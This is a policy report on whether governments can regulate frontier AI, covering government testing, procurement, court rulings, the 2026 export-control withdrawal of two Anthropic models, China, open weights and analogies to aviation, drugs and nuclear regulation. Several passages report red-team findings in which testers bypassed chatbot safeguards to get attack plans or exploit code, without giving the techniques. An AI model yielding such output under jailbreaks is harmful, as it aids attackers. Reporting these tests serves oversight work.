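Outsiders know enough to be useful, since they have found quite a lot that AI companies had missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had discovered two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

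CAISI can examine some models without anyone's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models for anyone to download, and CAISI evaluated them in 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported, according to GovConExec, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

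GAO needed neither special access nor a specialist AI agency to test whether popular chatbots would help a terrorist. It chose the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO then randomly assigned each one either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. Its investigators posed as ordinary users.

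In GAO's tests, all four chatbot platforms took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's November 2026 report on the tests, says the plans included specific targets, times and methods. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with well-known techniques. None of the information was new, but GAO concluded that the chatbots had put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

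These tests show that a general audit office can catch a safeguard failing. They also illustrate the pacing problem, because GAO ran them in spring and released the results in mid-November, and by then users had moved on to newer models. The tests can't rank the four companies, because each platform faced only one kind of attack and GAO did not disclose which was which. Nor do they measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, which would require a second group of investigators working without it.

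Sometimes a test needs both a company's better tools and a government's secret information. In a 2026 Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the exercise together. The official cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit the weaknesses as quickly as it found them. Neither side could have learned this alone, which is a reason for close cooperation. But a government that depends on a company's model to check its own defences may hesitate to punish that company.

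### When the government is the customer

A government department that buys AI can set conditions and refuse to buy if they aren't met, so it should be able to control companies more easily than a regulator can. GAO's April 2026 report on acquisitions suggests that departments often lack the knowledge to use that leverage. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025 and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. The 13 purchases were not chosen as a representative sample, so the report identifies problems but cannot establish how common they are.

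Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to speed up decisions on benefits struggled to work out how to compare bidders. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which picks out objects in images and video, without well-defined requirements, and officials later found they could not hold the suppliers to weekly deliverables. An emergency-planning team at another agency used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the supplier to test the product after delivery.

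Speed was also a problem at every agency. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said that a standard contract could take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. GAO also found that four of the agencies were not systematically recording what they had learned, so each new team could repeat the last one's mistakes. It told all four to start, and they agreed. Better management could fix this without new science.

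The Army did better when suppliers of targeting software for a new combat vehicle proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Officials rejected the proposal. To make that decision, they needed to understand the price and the Army's needs, but not the mathematics of the model.

Some staff shortages are not about money. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of October 2026 counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office meant to oversee responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

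### What money and law can fix

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring experts. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market flotation gave hundreds of its employees more than $100 million each, and Hatheway says that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. No government will match those rewards, but it doesn't need to hire the whole field. The British institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 in 2025, well above normal civil service pay, and it has attracted enough specialists to test frontier models. GAO, which audits other government agencies, plans to hire its own AI experts over the next few years (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

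Governments can also borrow engineers from companies or universities for a year or two, an arrangement called a secondment. These engineers bring up-to-date knowledge, but they may go easy on an old employer or hope to return to it. A rule that keeps them away from their own company's models would reduce this risk. But because there are so few frontier companies, it would also keep some of the best-informed people away from the models they know best.

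Access is easier to fix, because a statute could guarantee testers access to unreleased models, their internals and the company's own test results. When a company grants access voluntarily, it can delay, narrow or withdraw it, and a tester that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Providing computing power takes more money. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. But a public tester needs only enough to run and examine models, which costs far less than training them.

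Other shortages would remain even with a generous budget. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Ten times as many examiners could run more of today's tests and check them better, but they would still lack a theory connecting test scores to behaviour in the world. Regulators will also keep learning about new abilities after the companies do, at least when the companies are looking for them. Access shortens that delay from months to days but does not eliminate it.

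### How the Supreme Court has limited American agencies

For forty years, American agencies had some freedom to interpret old laws to cover new technology. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

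This matters for AI because most of the statutes an agency might use are older than the technology. If an agency decided that its power over dangerous "products" covered an AI model, the company could sue, and a judge with no technical training would choose the best reading of the word. Courts in different parts of the country could disagree for years. Under the ruling, Congress can still explicitly delegate a decision to an agency. A new law could tell an agency to define which models count as frontier AI and to revise the definition every year, and courts would have to respect that definition as long as the agency stayed within its instructions. But Congress would have to pass that law first, a slow step that agencies could avoid when they were able to rely on vague old statutes.

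The second change, Kornbluh reports, is that the Court has now allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. From 1935 the Court had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, from dismissal without good cause. The agencies keep their experts, but their heads have more reason to hesitate before publishing an awkward finding about a company the president favours or sparing one the president dislikes. Because the Court based its decision on the Constitution, Congress cannot restore the protection with an ordinary law. CAISI never had this protection, and the White House's growing role there shows how close political control of a testing body can become.

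Kornbluh proposes that Congress leave less to the agency by writing specific duties and deadlines into the law, along with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the dumping of certain wastes on land from fixed dates unless regulators had set treatment standards by then. An industry that dislikes regulation usually benefits from delay, but a strict default gives it a reason to want the agency to finish on time. However, a detailed statute is harder to update than an agency's rule, so Congress would do best to fix the deadlines and leave the technical thresholds open to revision.

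### How fast governments need to be

Kornbluh wants democracy to work "at the speed of AI", and cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that this is the right measure of speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they call for reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

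GAO's work on procurement supports the view that the regulators of AI in hospitals, banks and public benefits have longer to prepare than release dates suggest. If a department needs two years to sign a contract, a better model will not transform its work next month. Regulators can watch early adopters, correct mistakes and use the law they already have.

GAO's chatbot tests, however, suggest that for some kinds of misuse, new abilities become dangerous almost as soon as people can use them. Each attack plan took less than a day, and a person planning an attack does not need a purchasing department's approval or a retrained workforce. A government can respond without writing a new rule at that speed if it already has the power to act. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Governments therefore have to pass laws and hire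 examiners in advance, because both take time.

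## Is AI too powerful or too important for governments to restrain?

The best test so far of whether AI companies have become too powerful for governments to restrain came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two of its models. The company had more specialists than any regulator and hundreds of millions of users, yet it obeyed the US government within hours. Its compliance does not settle two other arguments against restraint, that a country that restrains its own companies lets China take the lead and that models spread beyond the reach of any one country's laws.

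### The order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose.

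Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. In any case, as Just Security explained, the president could not have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the framework also gives the 30 days no purpose beyond establishing whether a model is covered. The order does not specify what officials should do if they find a danger.

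Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the review period was 90 days until lobbying shortened it. If so, the industry had a good deal of influence over the terms, but that influence did little to protect one company ten days later.

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

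The department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to obtain a licence, without the public notice and comments that a new rule would need. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

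The law probably doesn't reach that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access by foreigners, which suggests its members thought existing law did not.

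The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied.

The government published very little of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter, which Bloomberg printed four days later, cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from every country and named no military use for the models.

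On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic, in exchange, agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

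### OpenAI obeyed without an order

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 companies, although it had planned a public launch. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices had asked for the limit, and Sam Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI publicly objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but complied. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

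| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export-control law, applied by letter | None cited; a White House request |
| Effect | Anthropic withdrew both models from all users | OpenAI limited the launch to about 20 companies |
| Speed | Hours to take effect; lifted after 18 days | In force at launch; broad release cleared after 12 days |
| Reasons given | "National security", with no details in the letter | A wish to test security before a wider release, according to press reports |

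These events are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies have become too powerful for the US government to restrain. Anthropic gave up its newest products at real cost, and OpenAI gave up a launch without even receiving a legal order. Both companies have offices, staff, bank accounts and customers in the United States, all of which are hard to move.

Other governments have much less power over American AI companies. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the American order took it away within days. The EU can bar a company from its market, but it can't make an American company supply a model that Washington has told it to withhold. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch".

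Stopping a release is also a limited restraint. Chatham House points out that it doesn't slow frontier development, since a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. And an order to a company works only while the company controls its model.

### The power to stop a release and the ability to judge it

The June order was a response to a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this could make a cyberweapon operable. He also said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

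Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test, and the government published nothing to contradict it.

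A simple calculation shows what officials needed to know. Let C be the cost of suspending a model, H the harm that the suspension would prevent if a reported flaw is serious, and p the probability that it is. Suspension is worthwhile when

p × H > C

If C were $100 million and H were $10 billion, for example, any chance of a serious flaw above 1% would justify the cost. The Commerce Department could impose C with a single letter, but having that power didn't help it estimate p or H. H includes only the harm that attackers couldn't do with other tools. If Anthropic's tests were right, H was close to zero for this technique, because attackers could have used Haiku instead.

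By the same formula, a short suspension can be reasonable even if the flaw turns out to be minor. On the first evening, officials had a warning from a credible company and little time to check it. Each day of controls adds to C, while testing should make p clearer. Officials therefore needed better evidence to keep the controls for 18 days than to impose them.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the government had that evidence. It may have lifted the controls because it learned the flaw was minor, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, or because Anthropic promised to cooperate in future. The government did have people who could judge. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily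 strong. It is unclear whether anyone consulted them before sending the letter.

There was also no agreed standard for how serious a flaw must be before a government should act. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
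- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first point if weaker models can do the same. A public scale like this would have made the government's decision easier to check, although it would also apply to the companies drafting it.

### Licensing without a licensing law

People with very different politics have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. In August, the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that no single step amounted to licensing but that all of them together did, because the government was deciding what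 standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it.

Adam Conner, who wrote the August article, returned to the subject in October in the online journal *Lawfare*. By then the administration had finished its voluntary framework but not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

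Whether this is licensing depends on whether a company can refuse. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and then received an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request. Conner infers that the order to Anthropic served as a threat to OpenAI. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials for a month and said cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release.

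In some ways the companies are worse off than they would be under a real licensing law, which would specify which products need approval, what an applicant has to prove and how to appeal. Officials told companies in August that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk. According to Fortune (2026), they had not clearly defined either condition. Smaller developers worried that large companies were shaping the rules in private and that customers would prefer "government-approved" models.

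The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation", the title of their 2025 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. They consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The Anthropic case fits this description well because the letter was confidential, Congress never voted on the policy, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks.

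Favouritism is also hard to detect when officials use their discretion in secret. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026, after labelling it a risk to the military's supply chain, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that officials were not simply punishing one company. But Conner notes that under such a system, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

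Free-market advocates also object. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, expect unexplained orders to make companies "slow-walk new models".

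These critics disagree about how much the government should regulate, but all of them object to power without published limits, which is different from opposing any government power to stop a release. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic protested but repeated its support for a statutory power to block unsafe releases.

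The administration's view of AI's importance has changed too. In 2025 it called AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy". By the end of June 2026, the CIA director was comparing the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which no government leaves to private companies.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned in June that the new limits could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The outcome depends on how large the American lead is and how much the limits would shrink it.

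The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. A United Nations scientific panel, cited by Tanner and colleagues, estimated in 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The US lead in released models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

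A 30-day review is a substantial part of a three-month lead, so the race argument is serious, but the delay doesn't accumulate. If every American model comes out a month late while its maker carries on with the next one, the public lead shrinks by one month in total. The lead inside the laboratories need not shrink, although a company may lose some revenue and learn less from users. Chatham House complains that such reviews don't slow the frontier, but the same point should reassure people who fear that they will. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rule that halted training.

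Releasing models quickly can also help China. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of distilling its models, which requires access to them. Delaying releases or limiting access would give these developers less to copy.

The race argument is stronger when applied to customers. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its "borderless access". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this as the market's response and argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American AI. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the order helped it market the model but not improve it. A predictable review before release would cause less of this damage than a sudden withdrawal, because customers would not have built anything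 on the model yet.

The argument also relies on the false assumption that China doesn't restrain its own companies. Beijing issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. More than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The agency can fine or suspend a provider.

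Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". That seems right, but China's reviews differ substantially from American safety testing. The 2023 rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment concerns political content. A model could satisfy the censors and still be very good at hacking. China's record is good evidence that paperwork and delay don't cripple an AI industry, but weaker evidence that China would hold back a dangerous model.

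The two authors also mention that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed some exports, even though these were better than Chinese chips. They take this as a sign that China is not putting rapid progress towards human-level AI above all else. But the stated aim was to build up China's own chip industry, so Beijing could equally be planning to compete over a longer period.

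### Why a rule can miss downloadable models

Anthropic could switch off Fable because users sent their requests to computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download them, run a copy and remove the safeguards. If a government later orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can delete only its own copy. Khawam (2026) stresses this loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

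A foreign developer may also have no reason to comply. The American framework excludes open models and relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, but a company in Beijing could still decline to join a voluntary scheme.

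Kimi K2.7, one of a family of downloadable Chinese models, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable in Anthropic's tests. The June order took Fable away from everyone who used it to defend software, while an attacker could have used Kimi to find the same vulnerabilities.

Law is an obstacle to regulating open-weight models even inside the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to doing so. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, an exemption that fits a popular open-weight model better than it fits Fable.

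Governments can still regulate the businesses that use such models. A hospital or bank has to obey domestic law whichever country its software comes from, and a state can bar its departments and cloud companies from running a particular model. These powers cover most ordinary uses, but not use by a criminal with a private copy.

A rule for closed models can at least give defenders time to prepare for that criminal. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models take six to seven months to catch up in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If a government limits the first release of a powerful closed model to people who defend software, they have roughly that long to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April had this purpose, and the June order set up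 a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. The delay helps only those who install the repairs in time, and small hospitals and local utilities are often slow to do so.

### Regulating through chips and data centres

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that the hardware used to train frontier models is a good point of control because, unlike software, it is not easy to copy. Large data centres are hard to hide, regulators can count chips, and a seller can refuse to supply them. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

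A government could stop rivals from buying chips, as the United States has tried to do with China, or require data centres at home to report very large training runs, so that officials know about a new model before it exists. If the UN panel's figures are right, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so those two governments could oversee most of it. But they would have to agree on what to look for, and neither trusts the other to report honestly.

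Graylin and Rosenwasser think the attempt to deny chips to China has failed. After three years of tightening controls, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese companies had learned to build cheaper models and were giving them away. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The 61% figure overstates their popularity, because many customers of American companies buy directly from those companies instead of through OpenRouter.

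The evidence against the controls is also less clear than it looks, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if China could have bought as many chips as it wanted. A five-to-one gap in computing power is consistent with successful controls, but American companies' enormous spending could also explain it. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap in model quality partly through distillation, which chip controls don't prevent.

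Chip controls also work better against some dangers than others. Training a new frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer, so controls do little to limit the use of models whose weights are already public. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a training run that needs a giant data centre today may fit into an ordinary one within a few years. Regulators who watch only the largest sites would see the first model with a dangerous ability but could miss later models that match it.

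## How have governments regulated other technologies that few people understand?

Governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, which few legislators could explain in detail. The legislature sets a broad aim in law, such as safe flight. A company that wants to sell a product has to prove that the product meets that aim, and specialists at a public agency check the proof. When accidents happen, the agency or the legislature changes the rules.

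| | Aircraft | New drugs | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim in the US statute | Safe flight, through minimum standards | Safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety |
| What the company must show | That the design meets each standard | Results of trials on people | Analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents |
| Who checks | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
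| What happens after an accident | Orders to repair or ground aircraft | New warnings or withdrawal | New safety requirements, as after Three Mile Island in 1979 |

### How the FAA certifies an airliner

Under FAA rules, any failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion hours of flight. No company could show this by flying. By the same 3/n formula that applies to AI tests, it would need 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how the failures combine. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and a system goes wrong only if two independent sensors fail in the same hour:

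1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

One in 10 billion is well within the limit. With a single sensor, the system would go wrong once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often. The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If ice can block both at once, the second one adds little protection.

The manufacturer does this work, the FAA decides whether to accept it, and members of Congress never have to understand the calculations. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It doesn't write the safety rules, so it has less reason to defend them.

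Flying has become far safer under this system. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 499 deaths on US airlines in 1960, or 44 per 100 million miles flown. Single years vary widely, with one death in 1980 and 526 in 1985, but the rate averaged about 1.5 per 100 million miles from 1996 to 2005. That average includes the people aboard the airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. MIT News reported that the worldwide risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

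Regulation is one reason flying became safer, but engines, radar and flight simulators also improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. US airlines still grew under strict approval rules, flying seven times as many miles in 2005 as in 1960.

### How the FDA approves a new drug

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and no law had required its maker to test it for safety. The next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide, it also made them show through well-controlled studies that the drugs worked. Congress left the FDA's doctors and statisticians to decide how many patients a trial needs and which statistical methods to use, so trial methods can change without a new statute.

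A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA, which can block trials on people. According to the FDA, an early trial usually involves 20 to 100 people, and the last trials before approval involve 300 to 3,000. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three. The company then submits its data, and FDA specialists check the analysis before deciding whether to approve the drug.

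Even a good trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean thousands of victims among several million users. GAO reported in 1990 that 102 of 198 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 turned out to have serious risks that led to new warnings or withdrawal.

The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known failure of drug regulation. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An earlier trial had already raised concerns, but the FDA could not simply order a stronger warning and spent more than a year negotiating one with Merck. The FDA's limited legal powers were a large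 part of the problem, and in 2007 Congress authorized it to order new warnings and further studies.

### What strict licensing has cost nuclear power

American commercial reactors have caused no known radiation deaths among the public, but the country has built very few in recent decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing one application. The NRC's technical review then took more than three years, whereas the FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within 10 months of accepting the application.

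Licensing explains only part of the high cost and delay of nuclear reactors. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licence in 2012, about four years after the application. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Most of the delay came after the licence, from unfinished designs, construction mistakes and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse. Regulation added some of the delay, for example by requiring the designers to protect new reactors against airliner impacts. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. France, which also licensed its reactors, connected more than 50 to the grid between 1977 and the mid-1990s, largely by repeating a few standard designs.

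Nuclear power is still the best example for people who think AI is too important to slow down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's job was to prevent accidents, and nobody held it responsible for the pollution from coal plants that reactors might have replaced. In 2024 Congress told the agency to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator would need a similar instruction and firm deadlines, because a four-year review would outlast several generations of models.

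### Why certification failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing could use a single sensor because it had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. It assumed that pilots would notice a malfunction and correct it, and federal guidance assumes that they will respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers about this test,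 and that no rule required it to.

The FAA had handed much of the checking to Boeing. Aviation authorities around the world let some of a manufacturer's employees certify work on their behalf, because those employees know the product best. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

These employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had faced "undue pressure". In 2013, one of these employees had agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which Boeing hoped would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign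 until after the first crash.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other official inquiries support much of it. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, separately found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The committee's chairman was Roger Wicker, one of the members of Congress who have rarely or never used AI. He didn't need to be an aerospace engineer, because whistleblowers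 brought his staff evidence.

Incentives were probably the main cause of the failure. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The law made this worse by letting Boeing keep important test results to itself. Complexity mattered less, since the basic flaw was easy to understand. In 2015, a Boeing employee representing the FAA had even asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, since the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

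In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose critical safety information and gives the FAA more control over their employees who act on its behalf.

### Why oversight failed before the 2008 financial crisis

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the agency that regulates futures trading, asked whether derivatives traded privately between companies needed more oversight. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and other senior officials objected, and Congress temporarily barred the agency from acting. In 2000 Congress banned federal and state regulation of these contracts.

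The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the 2000 law "a key turning point". The insurer AIG sold huge amounts of protection against mortgage losses without setting money aside to cover those losses, because no rule required it to. When house prices fell, AIG could not pay, and the government rescued it.

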